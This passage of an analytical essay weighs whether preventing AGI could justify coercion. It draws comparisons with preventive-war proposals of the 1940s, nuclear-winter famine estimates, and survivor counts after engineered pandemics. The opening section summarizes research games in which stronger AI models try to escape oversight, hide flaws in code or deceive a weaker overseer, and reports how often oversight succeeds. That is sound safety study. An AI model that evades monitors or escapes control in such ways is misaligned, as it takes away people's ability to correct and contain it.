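Tegmark has since proposed that AI developers attempt a similar calculation. "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'", he said, as reported in PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*. He, Engels and colleagues define the "Compton constant" as the probability that people will lose control of a powerful AI. Tegmark told The Guardian, in *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025), that his calculations gave a 90% probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. He wants several companies to calculate the constant in an agreed way, which he hopes would create political pressure for safety rules.

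Engels and colleagues take a first step by having AI models play games in which a weaker model tries to oversee a stronger one. When the stronger model is rated 400 points higher on a chess-style scale, they estimate that oversight would succeed 9.4% of the time in a simulated escape, 10% when the stronger model hides flaws in code, and 13.5% in Mafia, a party game about deception. In a debate game it would succeed 51.7% of the time, but a judge who guessed at random would do nearly as well.

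They also show how the risk builds up if people must repeatedly bring new systems under control and a single failure is permanent. If the constant is 10% and people face this test once a year, their chance of still being in control falls to 50% after about six and a half years. At Buck's figure of three in a million, that would take about 230,000 years.

These games differ greatly from the calculation in LA-602, where Konopinski and his colleagues compared two physical quantities and knew which way to exaggerate each to be safe. The models in the games misbehave because the researchers tell them to, and nobody knows whether that makes oversight look harder or easier than it would be with an AI that was really trying to escape. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their games are simplified and call for more realistic tests. They also note that experts' estimates of the risk range from negligible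 (Yann LeCun) through 10–20% (Dario Amodei) to high enough that losing control is the default outcome (Geoffrey Hinton).

A critic might conclude that no meaningful probability exists. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which predates Tegmark's proposal, answers a general version of this objection by comparing AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against launching it. The engineers had no large statistical trials to go on either. The paper argues that risk managers routinely rely on imprecise and contested expert judgments, and have no alternative when doing nothing is itself one of the choices.

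That seems right, but it is a reason to make an estimate, not to trust a particular one. The chance that an argument is flawed should lower very high estimates as well as raise tiny ones. Suppose that Tegmark's 90% comes from an argument with an even chance of being flawed, and that the risk is 10% if it is. The overall risk is then 50%, which is still alarming but leaves much more room for disagreement. A company that calculated its own constant would also have a commercial interest in a low answer, and Ord and colleagues warn that people who want a particular result tend to build models that produce it.

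Even an accurate Compton constant would not settle whether AGI meets the criterion, because it measures the chance of losing control, not the chance of never regaining it. Physics was enough to show that the harm from a burning atmosphere would be permanent, but Engels and colleagues calculate their half-life by assuming an answer to whether people could regain control from AI.

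## Proposals for preventive war during the American atomic monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from the summer of 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. During those years, some people argued that the United States should use the bomb, or threaten to use it, before anyone else could build one. Critics who say the proliferation argument proves too much usually have these proposals in mind. These proposals make a good test case because their supporters recorded their reasons and the United States did not follow their advice.

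### Russell's ultimatum

The philosopher Bertrand Russell was the best known of these supporters, although he had gone to prison for opposing the First World War. He believed that only a world government with overwhelming force could prevent an atomic war. In *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, the philosopher David Blitz quotes a letter that Russell wrote to a friend on 1 September 1945, less than a month after Hiroshima. Russell wrote that only an American war on Russia within two years, to establish a world empire by means of the bomb, could save the world, but that he "should not dream of advocating" it.

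Seven weeks later, he advocated something close to that in the magazine *Cavalcade*. He proposed that a confederation led by the United States should press the Soviet Union to join. If the Soviet government still refused after time to reflect, he thought war would be justified, and he added that a pretext "would not be difficult to find". His conditions were that peaceful persuasion had failed, that the war could be won without exhausting the winners, and that the resulting world government would be democratic and make later wars less likely.

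Perkins separates three positions that people confuse by calling them all preventive war: attacking regardless of what the other side does, issuing an ultimatum and expecting the other side to accept it, and issuing an ultimatum and expecting a refusal. From 1945 to 1947, Russell publicly held the second position. In December 1947, for example, he suggested telling Russia to join an alliance or face war, and said he was inclined to think Russia would give in.

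Russell was less hopeful in a private letter to Walter Marseille, an American correspondent, in May 1948. Communists had taken over Czechoslovakia that February, and he no longer thought the Russians would yield without a war. He expected that war to leave western Europe "lost to civilization for centuries" and still thought it worth fighting.

Blitz denies that Russell publicly advocated preventive war. He compares Russell to a police officer who threatens a suspect with the death penalty to get a confession, which is different from wanting an execution. The distinction is fair to Russell, but it doesn't help the proliferation argument much, because a threat to bomb a country is still coercion, and Russell himself said in 1959 that "you can't threaten unless you're prepared to have your bluff called".

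Russell's later accounts are unreliable. In 1953, he called the story that he had supported a preventive atomic war "a Communist invention". Six years later, a BBC interviewer asked whether he had advocated one, and he replied that it was entirely true and that he did not repent. He explained the contradiction by saying he had forgotten his earlier view. Perkins finds this hard to believe, because Russell had admitted in a 1951 letter to a magazine that he once hoped threats would work, and his 1953 denial referred to that letter. Perkins suspects that Russell wanted to draw attention away from what he had written to Marseille.

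### Von Neumann and the talk of 1950

The most quoted line in favour of preventive war comes from the mathematician John von Neumann, who had worked on the design of the bomb. *Passing of a Great Mind* (Blair, 1957), an obituary in *Life* magazine, quotes him as saying about the Russians, "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" Blair dates the remark to 1950, when the Soviet Union already had its own bomb. An attack could no longer have preserved the American monopoly, so the remark is a poor example of the proliferation argument.

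According to Blair's summary of his earlier views, von Neumann urged the United States after the war to build more powerful bombs and use them before the Soviets had any. He thought that the world had become too small for independent nations and that world government was inevitable, but that nobody could establish it while Soviet communism controlled half the globe.

People outside mathematics and philosophy reasoned this way too. Time's *Pax Americana* describes "cocktail-party pundits" who asked why the United States did not bomb Russia at once, and who argued that a single calculated war was the quickest route to world government. Like Russell, they wanted a permanent authority that could stop every country from building the bomb, not just Russia, since other countries would still be able to build one after Russia's defeat.

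### The Baruch Plan

The main peaceful alternative began as a report by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal. They wanted to work towards eliminating nuclear weapons through openness and cooperation, with little emphasis on punishment, according to a Los Alamos National Laboratory history of the period. The financier Bernard Baruch toughened the plan before presenting it to the United Nations in June 1946. Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) quotes him telling the delegates that they had come "to make a choice between the quick and the dead". He wanted "condign punishments" for violators, and no country able to escape them by using its veto. Time's *International Faces to the Sun* reports that delegates privately criticized the veto clause as unrealistic.

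The Baruch Plan would have required the Soviet government to accept intrusive inspections in return for what the 2026 essay *you need to know about the baruch plan* calls "a pinky promise" that the Americans would eventually give up their own bombs. The Soviet government abstained when the plan came to a vote on 31 December 1946. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* attributes the failure to both sides. The Soviets refused to give up the veto, and the Americans, who were sending their soldiers home while Soviet troops remained in eastern Europe, would not give up the bomb without adequate controls.

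A gentler plan might also have failed. Soviet documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* suggest that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, may not have thought an agreement was possible or even desirable. Still, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) conclude from these years in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that radical plans for international control can win broad support.

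Russell wanted to threaten war unless the Soviets accepted Baruch's terms. Albert Einstein, who also wanted a world government, disagreed. He proposed inviting the Russians to join one, forming it without them if they refused, and allowing them to join later.

### Why American officials rejected preventive war

NSC-68, a secret paper prepared for the US National Security Council in 1950, considered four options: continuing existing policy, retreating into isolation, going to war, and rapidly building up Western strength. It recommended the build-up rather than war, even though it estimated that within four years a surprise Soviet attack could seriously damage vital centres of the United States.

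They nevertheless ruled out starting a war, partly because they thought it would fail. They expected that atomic attacks alone would probably not make the Soviet government surrender, and that its armies could still overrun most of Europe and Asia. The long struggle that followed would destroy free institutions in western Europe and badly damage the region's capacity to recover. They also thought that a surprise attack would be "morally corrosive", that many people would doubt its justice, and that victory would do little to settle the conflict between the two systems. They made an exception only for a strike to counter an attack that was already on its way or about to begin.

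When the officials discussed recovery, they meant recovery from the preventive war itself, not from a Soviet attack. Anyone who proposes to halt AGI by force has to answer the same kind of objection about the damage that force would do.

Some Americans continued to discuss the idea. In *War Now?*, Time examines a general's 1950 talk of striking Soviet "atomic nests" and raises similar doubts. The magazine guesses that the Soviets had 10 to 60 bombs, which they could have hidden, and predicts that the Red Army would take western Europe while the two sides exchanged atomic strikes. Perkins also mentions secret Pentagon plans from 1946 to 1950 for surprise nuclear attacks, though these plans do not show that the government had decided to attack.

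### How well the premises fit the bomb

The supporters of force in the 1940s accepted close relatives of the premises in the proliferation argument.

| Premise | The version from the 1940s | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The capability spreads | Russell was sure that Russia would soon learn to make the bomb | The Soviet Union tested one in 1949 |
| One careless use is fatal | Russell expected a war that would wreck civilization | Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945 |
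| Agreements to abstain will not hold | Russell thought states would break any promise not to use the bomb | The Baruch Plan failed, but later treaties slowed the spread of weapons |
| The first holder can stop the others | Russell expected a short war if only one side had bombs | The United States never tried, and its officials doubted that bombs alone would be enough |

The second row contains the largest difference from AGI. Russell feared a war between two armed blocs, and neither bloc could destroy civilization by building one bomb carelessly. A second country with the bomb was therefore dangerous but not a catastrophe in itself, and its government could choose not to use it. In the proliferation argument, a careless builder of AGI causes the catastrophe without choosing to, so threatening retaliation is much less useful. Defenders can point to this difference without claiming anything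 about whether survivors would recover.

### Applying the criterion in the 1940s

The United States had 9 nuclear weapons in 1946 and 170 in 1949, according to figures its government later declassified. If each of those 170 had killed 140,000 people, which is near the top of the usual estimates for Hiroshima, they would have killed about 24 million. That is roughly 1% of the people then alive, and far fewer than died in the Second World War. A third world war would have killed many others by ordinary means, but the weapons of the time could not have come close to ending humanity.

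The world's stockpile was vastly larger at its peak in 1986, with an estimated 64,000 to 70,000 weapons. Many were hydrogen bombs, far more powerful than the Hiroshima bomb. Whether a war with those weapons could have caused permanent harm depends largely on how the smoke would have affected the climate.

Supporters of preventive war were mostly worried about future arsenals. In a letter of September 1945, Russell predicted a war that would begin with the total destruction of London and "leave a world without civilized people". In a lecture in Amsterdam two years later, he said that such a war would leave nothing of western Europe except a few military outposts, according to the New Zealand news agency NZPA.

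In the 1945 letter, he also wrote that survivors would have to build everything afresh, so he was predicting a terrible harm that people would eventually recover from. If only permanent harm can justify coercion, his case fails on his own forecast. Defenders of the criterion want this result, but it depends on a guess about recovery that nobody in 1945 could check. Someone who shared all his other beliefs but thought rebuilding unlikely would have got the opposite answer from the criterion.

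It also seems odd that the certainty of a war followed by centuries of ruin would not have been enough to justify preventive war. It probably would have been under Bostrom's threshold, which is the death of 15% of the world's population.

Russell's later views are even harder to reconcile with the criterion, because he supported coercion while he thought civilization could be rebuilt and opposed it once he thought everyone might die. The *Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (Russell and Einstein, 1955) warned of "universal death", an unbounded and irreversible harm, yet by then Russell had stopped recommending threats of war. The Spectator (1996) connects his change of mind to the Soviet hydrogen bomb, and quotes Winston Churchill saying in 1955 that the atomic bomb had not taken the world beyond human control.

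Russell's two positions were consistent. He thought a threat might prevent the catastrophe while only one side had the bomb, but might cause it once both sides had hydrogen bombs. A defender of the distinction between recoverable and permanent harm can accept this by adding that force must be likely to work, but then the likelihood of success explains Russell's two positions better than the permanence of the harm does.

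Comparing the bomb with AGI also risks a double standard if the bomb's harm counts as bounded because the United States had only 170 bombs in 1949, while AGI's counts as unbounded because of what future systems might do. A fair comparison would match the 1949 arsenal with the harm that present AI systems can do, or future AI systems with the hydrogen bombs that Teller was already imagining in 1942.

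### Whether the peace was safe or lucky

On one reading of later events, the supporters of preventive war were simply mistaken about the future. In a 1948 article, Russell listed six ways the conflict with the Soviet Union might end. He most favored a lasting division of the world into two blocs but thought it unlikely, and he considered a Soviet return to capitalism highly improbable. The division into two blocs lasted about four decades, and something like a Soviet return to capitalism followed.

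It was possible to foresee this. The American diplomat George Kennan argued in 1947 that Soviet leaders were in no hurry, because they believed history was on their side, and that patient containment would work better than threats. On this reading, advocates of preventive war were wrong to treat a war between armed rivals as almost inevitable, and people could make the same error about AGI.

The world may instead have avoided nuclear war by luck. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped signalling charges on a Soviet submarine that was carrying a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, its captain wanted to fire the torpedo and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, dissuaded him. In November 1979, a training program caused American warning screens to show a massive Soviet attack. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles, and the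 officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm.

Decades without nuclear war are weaker evidence against this reading than they seem. If the risk had been 1% every year since the first Soviet test, a nuclear war within 77 years would have been more likely than not, but the chance of avoiding one would still have been 46%.

The gap that Tegmark and Bostrom found in the argument about particle colliders is a problem here too, since only survivors can examine the record. Suppose a historian is comparing a safe history, with a 1% chance of nuclear war, to a dangerous one, with a 60% chance. Peace had a 99% chance in the first and 40% in the second, so seeing peace would ordinarily raise the odds of the safe history by a factor of about 2.5.

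But if a war would have killed everyone, every historian who exists sees peace in either history. On one common way of reasoning, the record then doesn't change the odds. If a war would have left half of all people alive, some historians would be writing after a war, so seeing peace raises the odds by a factor of about 1.7. The correction is therefore largest for the catastrophes that meet the criterion, and small for wars that most people would survive.

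Philosophers disagree about whether to make this correction. Some think a person's own existence is evidence for histories in which more people survive. If they are right, the factor goes back to 2.5 in each case.

Near misses are more informative than survival itself, because survivors can count them whether the period was safe or dangerous, and should expect to find more if it was dangerous. They are still ambiguous. Petrov's false alarm, for example, is evidence both that the warning system was faulty and that a human check on it worked.

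The *reductio* requires the case for preventive war to be absurd, which is harder to maintain if the world avoided nuclear war by luck. Suppose that a preventive war in 1948 would have killed 25 million people, and that letting the bomb spread carried a 10% chance of a war that killed a billion. Letting it spread would then cause 100 million expected deaths, four times as many as the preventive war, even though all of this harm might be recoverable. But the comparison assumes that the preventive war would have ended the danger. To end it, the United States would also have had to stop every other country that later tried to build a bomb, for as long as people knew how to build one.

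## Large nuclear war and the chance of recovery

By the time the world's nuclear stockpile peaked in 1986, scientists had begun to suspect that in a large war, smoke from burning cities would kill more people than the explosions. Defenders of the criterion usually hold that the harm from even a war with an arsenal of that size would be limited and recoverable. Researchers have done a fair amount of work on whether people would survive such a war, but very little on whether they could rebuild.

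### From burning cities to famine

A nuclear explosion over a city gives off enough heat to ignite materials kilometres away. The blast wave that follows puts out some of these fires and starts others by wrecking buildings. If there is enough fuel, the fires can merge into a firestorm, and its rising hot air carries soot high into the atmosphere.

How long soot stays in the air depends largely on how high it rises. In the lower atmosphere, rain washes it out within days or weeks. No rain falls in the stratosphere, the layer above the clouds, so soot that gets there stays for years, as Vilhelmsson and Baum explain in *Public health and nuclear winter* (2023). Sunlight also heats the dark smoke and makes it rise further. Robock and colleagues found in *Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts* (2007) that, because of this, even a war with 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs could cool the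 world for years.

In a nuclear winter, soot spreads around the globe and blocks sunlight. Land cools within weeks, rainfall drops, and harvests fail even in countries that took no part in the war. Most of the winter's victims would die of hunger.

The US Congress ordered a new review of this whole chain, the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). Its expert committee described four scenarios for researchers to model: a war between major powers with 2,000 warheads, a smaller one with 400, a regional war with 150, and a single detonation. The committee assumed that countries would use about half of their stockpiles and hold back the rest. Many older studies assumed tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, more than now exist.

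According to the National Academies, scientists understand the climate better than most of the other steps. They know much less about how a modern city would burn, including the rubble left by bombing, and how people would behave afterwards. The uncertainty grows with each step. Rain might also remove much of the soot as it rises, which the committee called a major unknown.

The review contains no death toll. The committee ran no models of its own, did not connect its scenarios to outcomes, and left out radioactive fallout, which was outside its assignment. The review does not prove that nuclear winter is real or that it is a myth. Ross (2025) notes in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that existing studies largely agree that the planet would cool substantially if enough soot got high enough, but disagree about whether that much soot would get there.

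The committee said that once the smoke is thick enough, adding more may make little difference to the sunlight that reaches the ground, so the cooling could level off. It also said that changes to snow and ice, which reflect sunlight, might set off long-lasting ice age conditions. Most simulations cannot show whether that would happen because they stop after 15 to 20 years, according to *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* (Jehn, 2026). People lived through the last ice age, though nobody is known to have farmed during it.

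### The estimate of five billion deaths

The best-known estimate of the famine comes from a 2022 study led by the climate scientist Lili Xia. Xia and her colleagues used a climate model to calculate how six different amounts of soot in the stratosphere would change temperature, rainfall and sunlight. They put the results into a model of four crops (maize, rice, soybeans and wheat) and a model of ocean fisheries, then worked out how many calories each country would have in the second year after the war.

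| Soot (million tons) | Weapons | Deaths from the explosions | People without food at the end of the second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 | 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
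| 150 | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The first five rows are wars between India and Pakistan. The last row is a war in which bombs fall on the United States, Russia, China, Japan and three western European countries. Farmland then cools by as much as 14.8°C, and calories from crops fall by about 90% three to four years after the war.

These numbers are out of 6.7 billion people, the 2010 population of the countries in the study. Even in the last row, between 1.0 and 1.4 billion people survive, depending on how much the two columns of deaths overlap. More could starve later, since the count stops before harvests reach their lowest point. In the 27-million-ton war, hunger alone would kill about 21% of people, which is above the 15% threshold Bostrom proposed for drastic measures.

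Xia and her colleagues assumed that international trade in food stops, that people eat all stored food in the first year, and that farmers do not switch to hardier crops. These assumptions make the modeled famine worse, but the researchers also left out shortages of fuel and fertilizer, radioactive contamination and extra ultraviolet light, all of which would add to it. With 47 million tons of soot, everyone could still eat enough if people ate all the crops now fed to livestock, wasted nothing and divided the food equally around the world.

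The worst case also uses more than twice as many warheads as the National Academies' largest scenario. Scaling the soot down in proportion gives about 68 million tons for 2,000 warheads, but that is a very rough guess because the yields and targets would differ.

### The dispute over soot

Scientists at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons doubt that so much soot would reach the stratosphere. In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, Reisner and colleagues (2018) at Los Alamos modelled the war in the first row of the table, from the fireballs to the global climate, and found limited and short-lived cooling, mostly around the Arctic. According to Mother Jones' *Even a Small Nuclear War Could Trigger a Global Apocalypse* (2019), they calculated that the war would produce about 4 million tons of carbon, compared with up to 5 million in the earlier work by Robock's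 group, but thought it would not stay in the air.

Robock's group objected that the Los Alamos data and code are not easily available, so outsiders cannot reproduce the result. Reisner's group criticized Robock's for overly pessimistic assumptions. The two sides also draw different lessons from forest fires. Reisner and colleagues point out that large forest fires have had little lasting effect on the climate. Xia and her colleagues point out that the sun heated smoke from fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019–20 and lifted it high into the stratosphere, as their model predicts. Those fires sent up at most 20,000 tons of soot, while the smallest amount in the table is 5 million tons, 250 times as much. Both observations can be correct, but they are weak evidence about what 5 million tons would do.

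Part of the answer may be what the bombs set on fire. Wagman and colleagues (2020) at Livermore, another weapons laboratory, modelled the same 100-bomb war in *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*. ZME Science reports that they found cooling of 1 to 1.5°C if dense urban areas burned, and little or none if suburbs did. The flammability of modern cities is therefore crucial, and Jehn writes that estimates of it still range from levels that would make nuclear winter impossible to levels that would make it certain.

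Ross thinks institutional interests have shaped this debate. If a successful first strike would starve the country that launched it, the ability to strike first is worth much less. The weapons laboratories benefit when policymakers value that ability. He grants that the university scientists were not politically neutral either. We cannot determine how high soot rises from either side's motives, but it seems fair to give less weight to a calculation that other scientists cannot check.

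The number of deaths depends heavily on which group is right, but whether humanity survives depends on it much less. If the Los Alamos group's findings also hold for large wars, which their study of 100 small bombs does not show, most of the deaths would come from the explosions and the breakdown that followed. If Xia's group is right, the worst war would leave about a billion people alive. Neither group's results imply that the soot would kill everyone.

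### How much of the famine people could prevent

The estimate of five billion deaths assumes very little adaptation. Jehn describes a 2024 study by Rivers and colleagues, which concluded that many, and potentially all, of the famine deaths could be prevented if trade continued and people adapted quickly on a huge scale. People could move crops to more suitable regions, farm seaweed, build greenhouses and grow protein from microbes in industrial tanks. In *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* (2022), Pham and colleagues designed balanced diets from such foods for the case with 150 million tons of soot.

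Jehn wrote his review with the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, a group that researches these foods, so he has some reason to be optimistic about them. But he acknowledges that although producing enough food would be physically and technically possible, almost nobody has studied how countries would keep trading and cooperating after a nuclear war. In the 2007–08 rice crisis, a far smaller shock led exporting countries to restrict sales. The world stores only about nine months of food, and losing fertilizer and pesticides could cut harvests by up to 70%, partly in addition to the damage from cooling.

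The food system also depends on other systems that might fail. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* warns that even a limited exchange could cause failures in water, power and finance just when people most need their governments. Jehn mentions a 2026 study that found the ground would freeze deeply enough to disrupt drinking water across much of the northern hemisphere. He suspects there are many other such problems that nobody has thought to study.

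A more authoritative assessment may come from the United Nations, whose last comparable study dates from 1988. The General Assembly voted in December 2024 to create a panel of independent scientists, and UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War* says the panel will report in 2027. Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026) described the panel's work as still under way in November 2026. The panel will cover radiation, which the National Academies left out. Its mandate covers the decades after a war, which is long enough to study famine but may be too short to study recovery.

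Masao Tomonaga, a doctor on the panel who survived the bombing of Nagasaki, hopes to show that a nuclear war "would annihilate the human race", according to The Japan Times. Taken literally, that claim is more extreme than any of the estimates above.

Headlines about the end of humanity can also obscure the distinction between recoverable and permanent harm. In October 2026, a commission of the medical journal *The Lancet* ranked nuclear war and malicious use of AI as the gravest of 17 threats to health. In *Nuclear war and malicious use of AI could end humanity by 2100*, Benton (2026) reports that the commission compared the threats by the years of healthy life people would lose between 2025 and 2100. That measure would not distinguish a collapse that lasted until 2150 from a permanent one.

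### Why survivors might rebuild

A billion people is about as many as were alive in 1800, when Britain was already industrializing. The survivors of a nuclear war would have advantages over the people of 1800, including modern crops, libraries and the knowledge that things like vaccines and electric motors are possible.

Extinction seems unlikely even with far fewer survivors. In a 2020 essay on whether the collapse of civilization would lead directly to extinction, Luisa Rodriguez considered a catastrophe that killed 90% of people, destroyed much of the infrastructure and caused a nuclear winter. She thought it exceedingly unlikely that humanity would then die out within about a generation. She was less confident about a catastrophe that left only 800,000 people alive, but still thought extinction fairly unlikely. In *Extinction of the human species* (2025), ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins also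 consider it unlikely that a nuclear war would directly cause extinction, as does the research organization RAND.

Some evidence comes from the eruption of Toba, a huge volcano, 74,000 years ago. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins note that more recent evidence casts doubt on scientists' earlier view that it nearly wiped out humanity. If that doubt is justified, people with no farms or food stores survived one of the largest eruptions of the past hundred thousand years without coming close to extinction.

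Toby Ord argues in *The Precipice* (2020) that isolated peoples have independently established civilization at least seven times. He thinks the survivors of a modern collapse would find it easier, because they could reforge scrap iron from ruined cities instead of smelting ore, and would still have domesticated plants and animals. William MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), also thinks survivors would probably recover, and describes Hiroshima's quick rebuilding. Trams were running on part of the network three days after the bomb, and the city regained its former population in little more than a decade. But Hiroshima could draw on the rest of Japan, so its recovery is weak evidence about a global collapse.

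Some places might not collapse. Australia does unusually well in Xia's worst case because it grows so much wheat. In the cooler climate, Australian wheat would grow better than it does now, or only slightly worse. New Zealand would also suffer less than most countries. Ord finds it hard to see why New Zealand and south-eastern Australia would not keep most of their technology and institutions.

These two countries contain only about 0.4% of the world's population, so their survival would barely reduce the death toll. But it could greatly reduce *q*, the chance that the harm is permanent, because a country that still had engineers, power stations and a working government could help people elsewhere rebuild. A refuge's value depends much more on the skills, infrastructure and institutions it preserves than on the number of people it saves.

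Researchers have started to examine how well such refuges would work. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* models how New Zealand might feed itself on hardy crops if it lost all trade, even with Australia. Jehn also lists studies of islands' dependence on imported fuel and of the medicines New Zealand would lose if trade collapsed. Xia and her colleagues expect refugees to arrive from hungrier countries. An enemy might also attack Australia because it is an American ally that hosts American military facilities.

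### Why they might not

Haydn Belfield's *Collapse, Recovery, and Existential Risk* (2023) connects research on past collapses with research on existential risk, two fields that have had little to do with each other. The connection is hard to make because earlier collapses were regional, and none on record affected every advanced society at once. When the western Roman Empire fell, people elsewhere still had cities, writing and trade, and could pass on what they knew.

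Survivors might lack the fuel to industrialize again. Britain industrialized with coal that miners could reach with simple tools, and people have since burned much of the most accessible coal. Ord replies that abandoned mines and stockpiles would be easier to use than anything available in the eighteenth century. MacAskill is more worried, and sees survivors' possible need for coal as a reason to leave accessible deposits in the ground. Survivors could also use charcoal, which Brazilian ironworks still burn, or hydroelectric dams. Relying on these substitutes might slow recovery a great deal without preventing it. Even a delay of a thousand years, though terrible for the people who lived through it, would not be permanent.

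Knowledge could disappear along with the institutions that use it. A library can preserve a textbook on metallurgy, but a steelworks also needs experienced workers, suppliers and someone to enforce contracts. Survivors would first have to spend most of their effort getting food, and the last people with specialized skills might die before they could train anyone. But to recover, civilization would only have to retain or regain the ability to keep improving, even if it took more than a generation to make computer chips again.

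Further wars could interrupt the rebuilding. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report that about 12,500 nuclear warheads still exist, so a war that used 2,000 would leave thousands for another. They also warn that a nuclear war would badly weaken the world's ability to respond to other threats. A pandemic that an intact civilization could contain might do much more harm to one without laboratories or working hospitals. If the survivors did rebuild, they would also eventually rediscover whatever technology had destroyed the previous civilization.

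Civilization might also recover materially but lose most of its prospects to tyranny. After a war, a government could take control of food, movement and information for good reasons and never give it back. Past tyrannies ended partly because they had rivals, and a single surviving power might not have any. This would be an existential catastrophe only if the tyranny were permanent, and it is hard to be confident that any government run by people would last forever. The worry is greater if the rulers later get technologies that make revolt impossible.

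### What the arguments imply about *q*

The chance that a large nuclear war would do permanent harm is roughly the chance that it leads to extinction, plus the chance that civilization collapses everywhere and never recovers, plus the chance of a permanent tyranny. The table uses invented inputs throughout to show two sets of beliefs that give very different answers.

| Given a large nuclear war, the chance of | Optimist | Pessimist |
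|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 0.01% | 0.5% |
| A collapse everywhere | 5% | 50% |
| No recovery from such a collapse | 1% | 15% |
| A permanent tyranny | 0.04% | 2% |
| Permanent loss (*q*) | 0.1% | 10% |

The research on famine and extinction fits the optimist's first row better than the pessimist's, though it does not establish a number that small. Refuges are a reason to doubt that civilization would collapse everywhere. But most of the pessimist's 10% comes from the failure to recover after a collapse, and there is hardly any direct evidence on that. Rodriguez's low estimates, for instance, are for extinction within decades, so someone could accept them all and still believe that survivors would never rebuild.

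Ord's own figures suggest something in between. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war over the next century at about 1 in 1,000, and warned that his estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of three. This figure is the chance of a war multiplied by *q*, the chance that its effects are permanent. It implies a *q* of 1% if a large nuclear war has a 10% chance of happening this century, and 5% if the war has a 2% chance.

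The difference between 0.1% and 10% greatly affects the criterion's result. Assume again that a large nuclear war has a 10% chance of happening this century. The chance that it causes permanent loss is then 1 in 10,000 for the optimist and 1 in 100 for the pessimist. If permanent loss is all that matters, an AGI project with a 1% chance of ending humanity is 100 times as dangerous as nuclear war by the optimist's estimate and equally dangerous by the pessimist's.

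The earlier model of expected loss, which also counts the immediate deaths, gives similar results. If the war kills 5 billion people and 10 trillion future lives are at stake, extinction is about 670 times as bad as the war when *q* is 0.1%, but only about 10 times as bad when *q* is 10%. Even for the optimist, permanent loss is a large part of the expected harm from the war, because a 0.1% chance of losing 10 trillion lives amounts to 10 billion expected deaths, twice as many as the war itself causes. If only 100 billion future lives were at stake, the same chance would amount to 100 million expected deaths.

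If a large nuclear war had a 10% chance of causing permanent harm, critics could repeat their objection with a later example. In the early 1960s, American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme before it produced a bomb, and decided against it. If another nuclear power would have made a large war noticeably more likely, the criterion would not have excluded that attack, and defenders would have needed some other reason to reject it. If the chance were 0.1%, defenders could reasonably answer that the risk of permanent harm was too small to justify an attack, unless they also relied on a future of many trillions of lives.

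Uncertainty about *q* does not help them, because the average depends mostly on the high estimates. Someone who considers 0.1% and 10% equally likely should use the average, about 5%, which makes extinction only about 20 times as bad as the war.

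## Engineered pandemics and the survivors they would leave

Unlike a nuclear war, which ends when the two sides stop firing or run out of weapons, a disease keeps spreading as long as infected people meet others who can catch it. It could therefore reach countries that nobody would ever bomb. 80,000 Hours' *Preventing catastrophic pandemics* argues that biotechnology may be reaching the point where someone could create a pandemic that kills more than half of the world's people. It adds that such a pandemic might cause extinction, or a collapse from which civilization never recovers. If that is right, AGI is not the only technology that meets the criterion of permanent harm.

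### How few people would be enough

Rabies kills almost everyone who goes untreated, and the 1918 flu reached almost every community in the world. But no existing disease combines the worst features of all the others, as Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) point out in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*. If an engineered disease did combine them, infected everyone alive and killed 99.99%, about 800,000 people would survive.

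| Share of people killed | Survivors out of 8 billion |
|---|---|
| 90% | 800 million |
| 99% | 80 million |
| 99.99% | 800,000 |
| 99.9999% | 8,000 |
| 99.99999% | 800 |

In conservation biology, a minimum viable population is the smallest group likely to persist. Its size depends on how long the group has to last and how much risk of extinction is acceptable. Under a rule of thumb from 1980, 50 breeding adults can avoid the worst effects of inbreeding for a while, and 500 can keep enough genetic variety for the long term. The whole group has to be several times larger, because not everyone has children.

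A 2007 review led by the ecologist Lochran Traill found a median estimate of about 4,200 individuals for the minimum viable population across some 200 species. The anthropologist Cameron Smith thought 14,000 to 44,000 people would be enough for a voyage to another star lasting several generations. Some real populations started with far fewer. Genetic studies suggest no more than a few hundred women founded the Māori population of New Zealand.

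By Traill's median, a disease would leave too few survivors only if it killed about 99.99995% of people, or all but one in two million. The 800,000 survivors in the example are nearly 200 times that median.

Where the survivors are matters a great deal, though. If one person in 10,000 survived at random, a city of a million people would have about 100 survivors, and most villages would have none. Only about a quarter of the survivors would be women of childbearing age, and many would be children, old or ill. They would all have to find each other. But they would have empty houses, working vehicles and far more tinned food than they could eat. A pandemic also leaves machines and libraries undamaged and does not cool the climate, so they would have some advantages in rebuilding over the survivors of a nuclear war.

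The same 800,000 people would have much better prospects if they survived because the disease never reached them. They would number about twice the population of Iceland and would be living in intact communities with their families, doctors and local governments.

### Reaching the last communities

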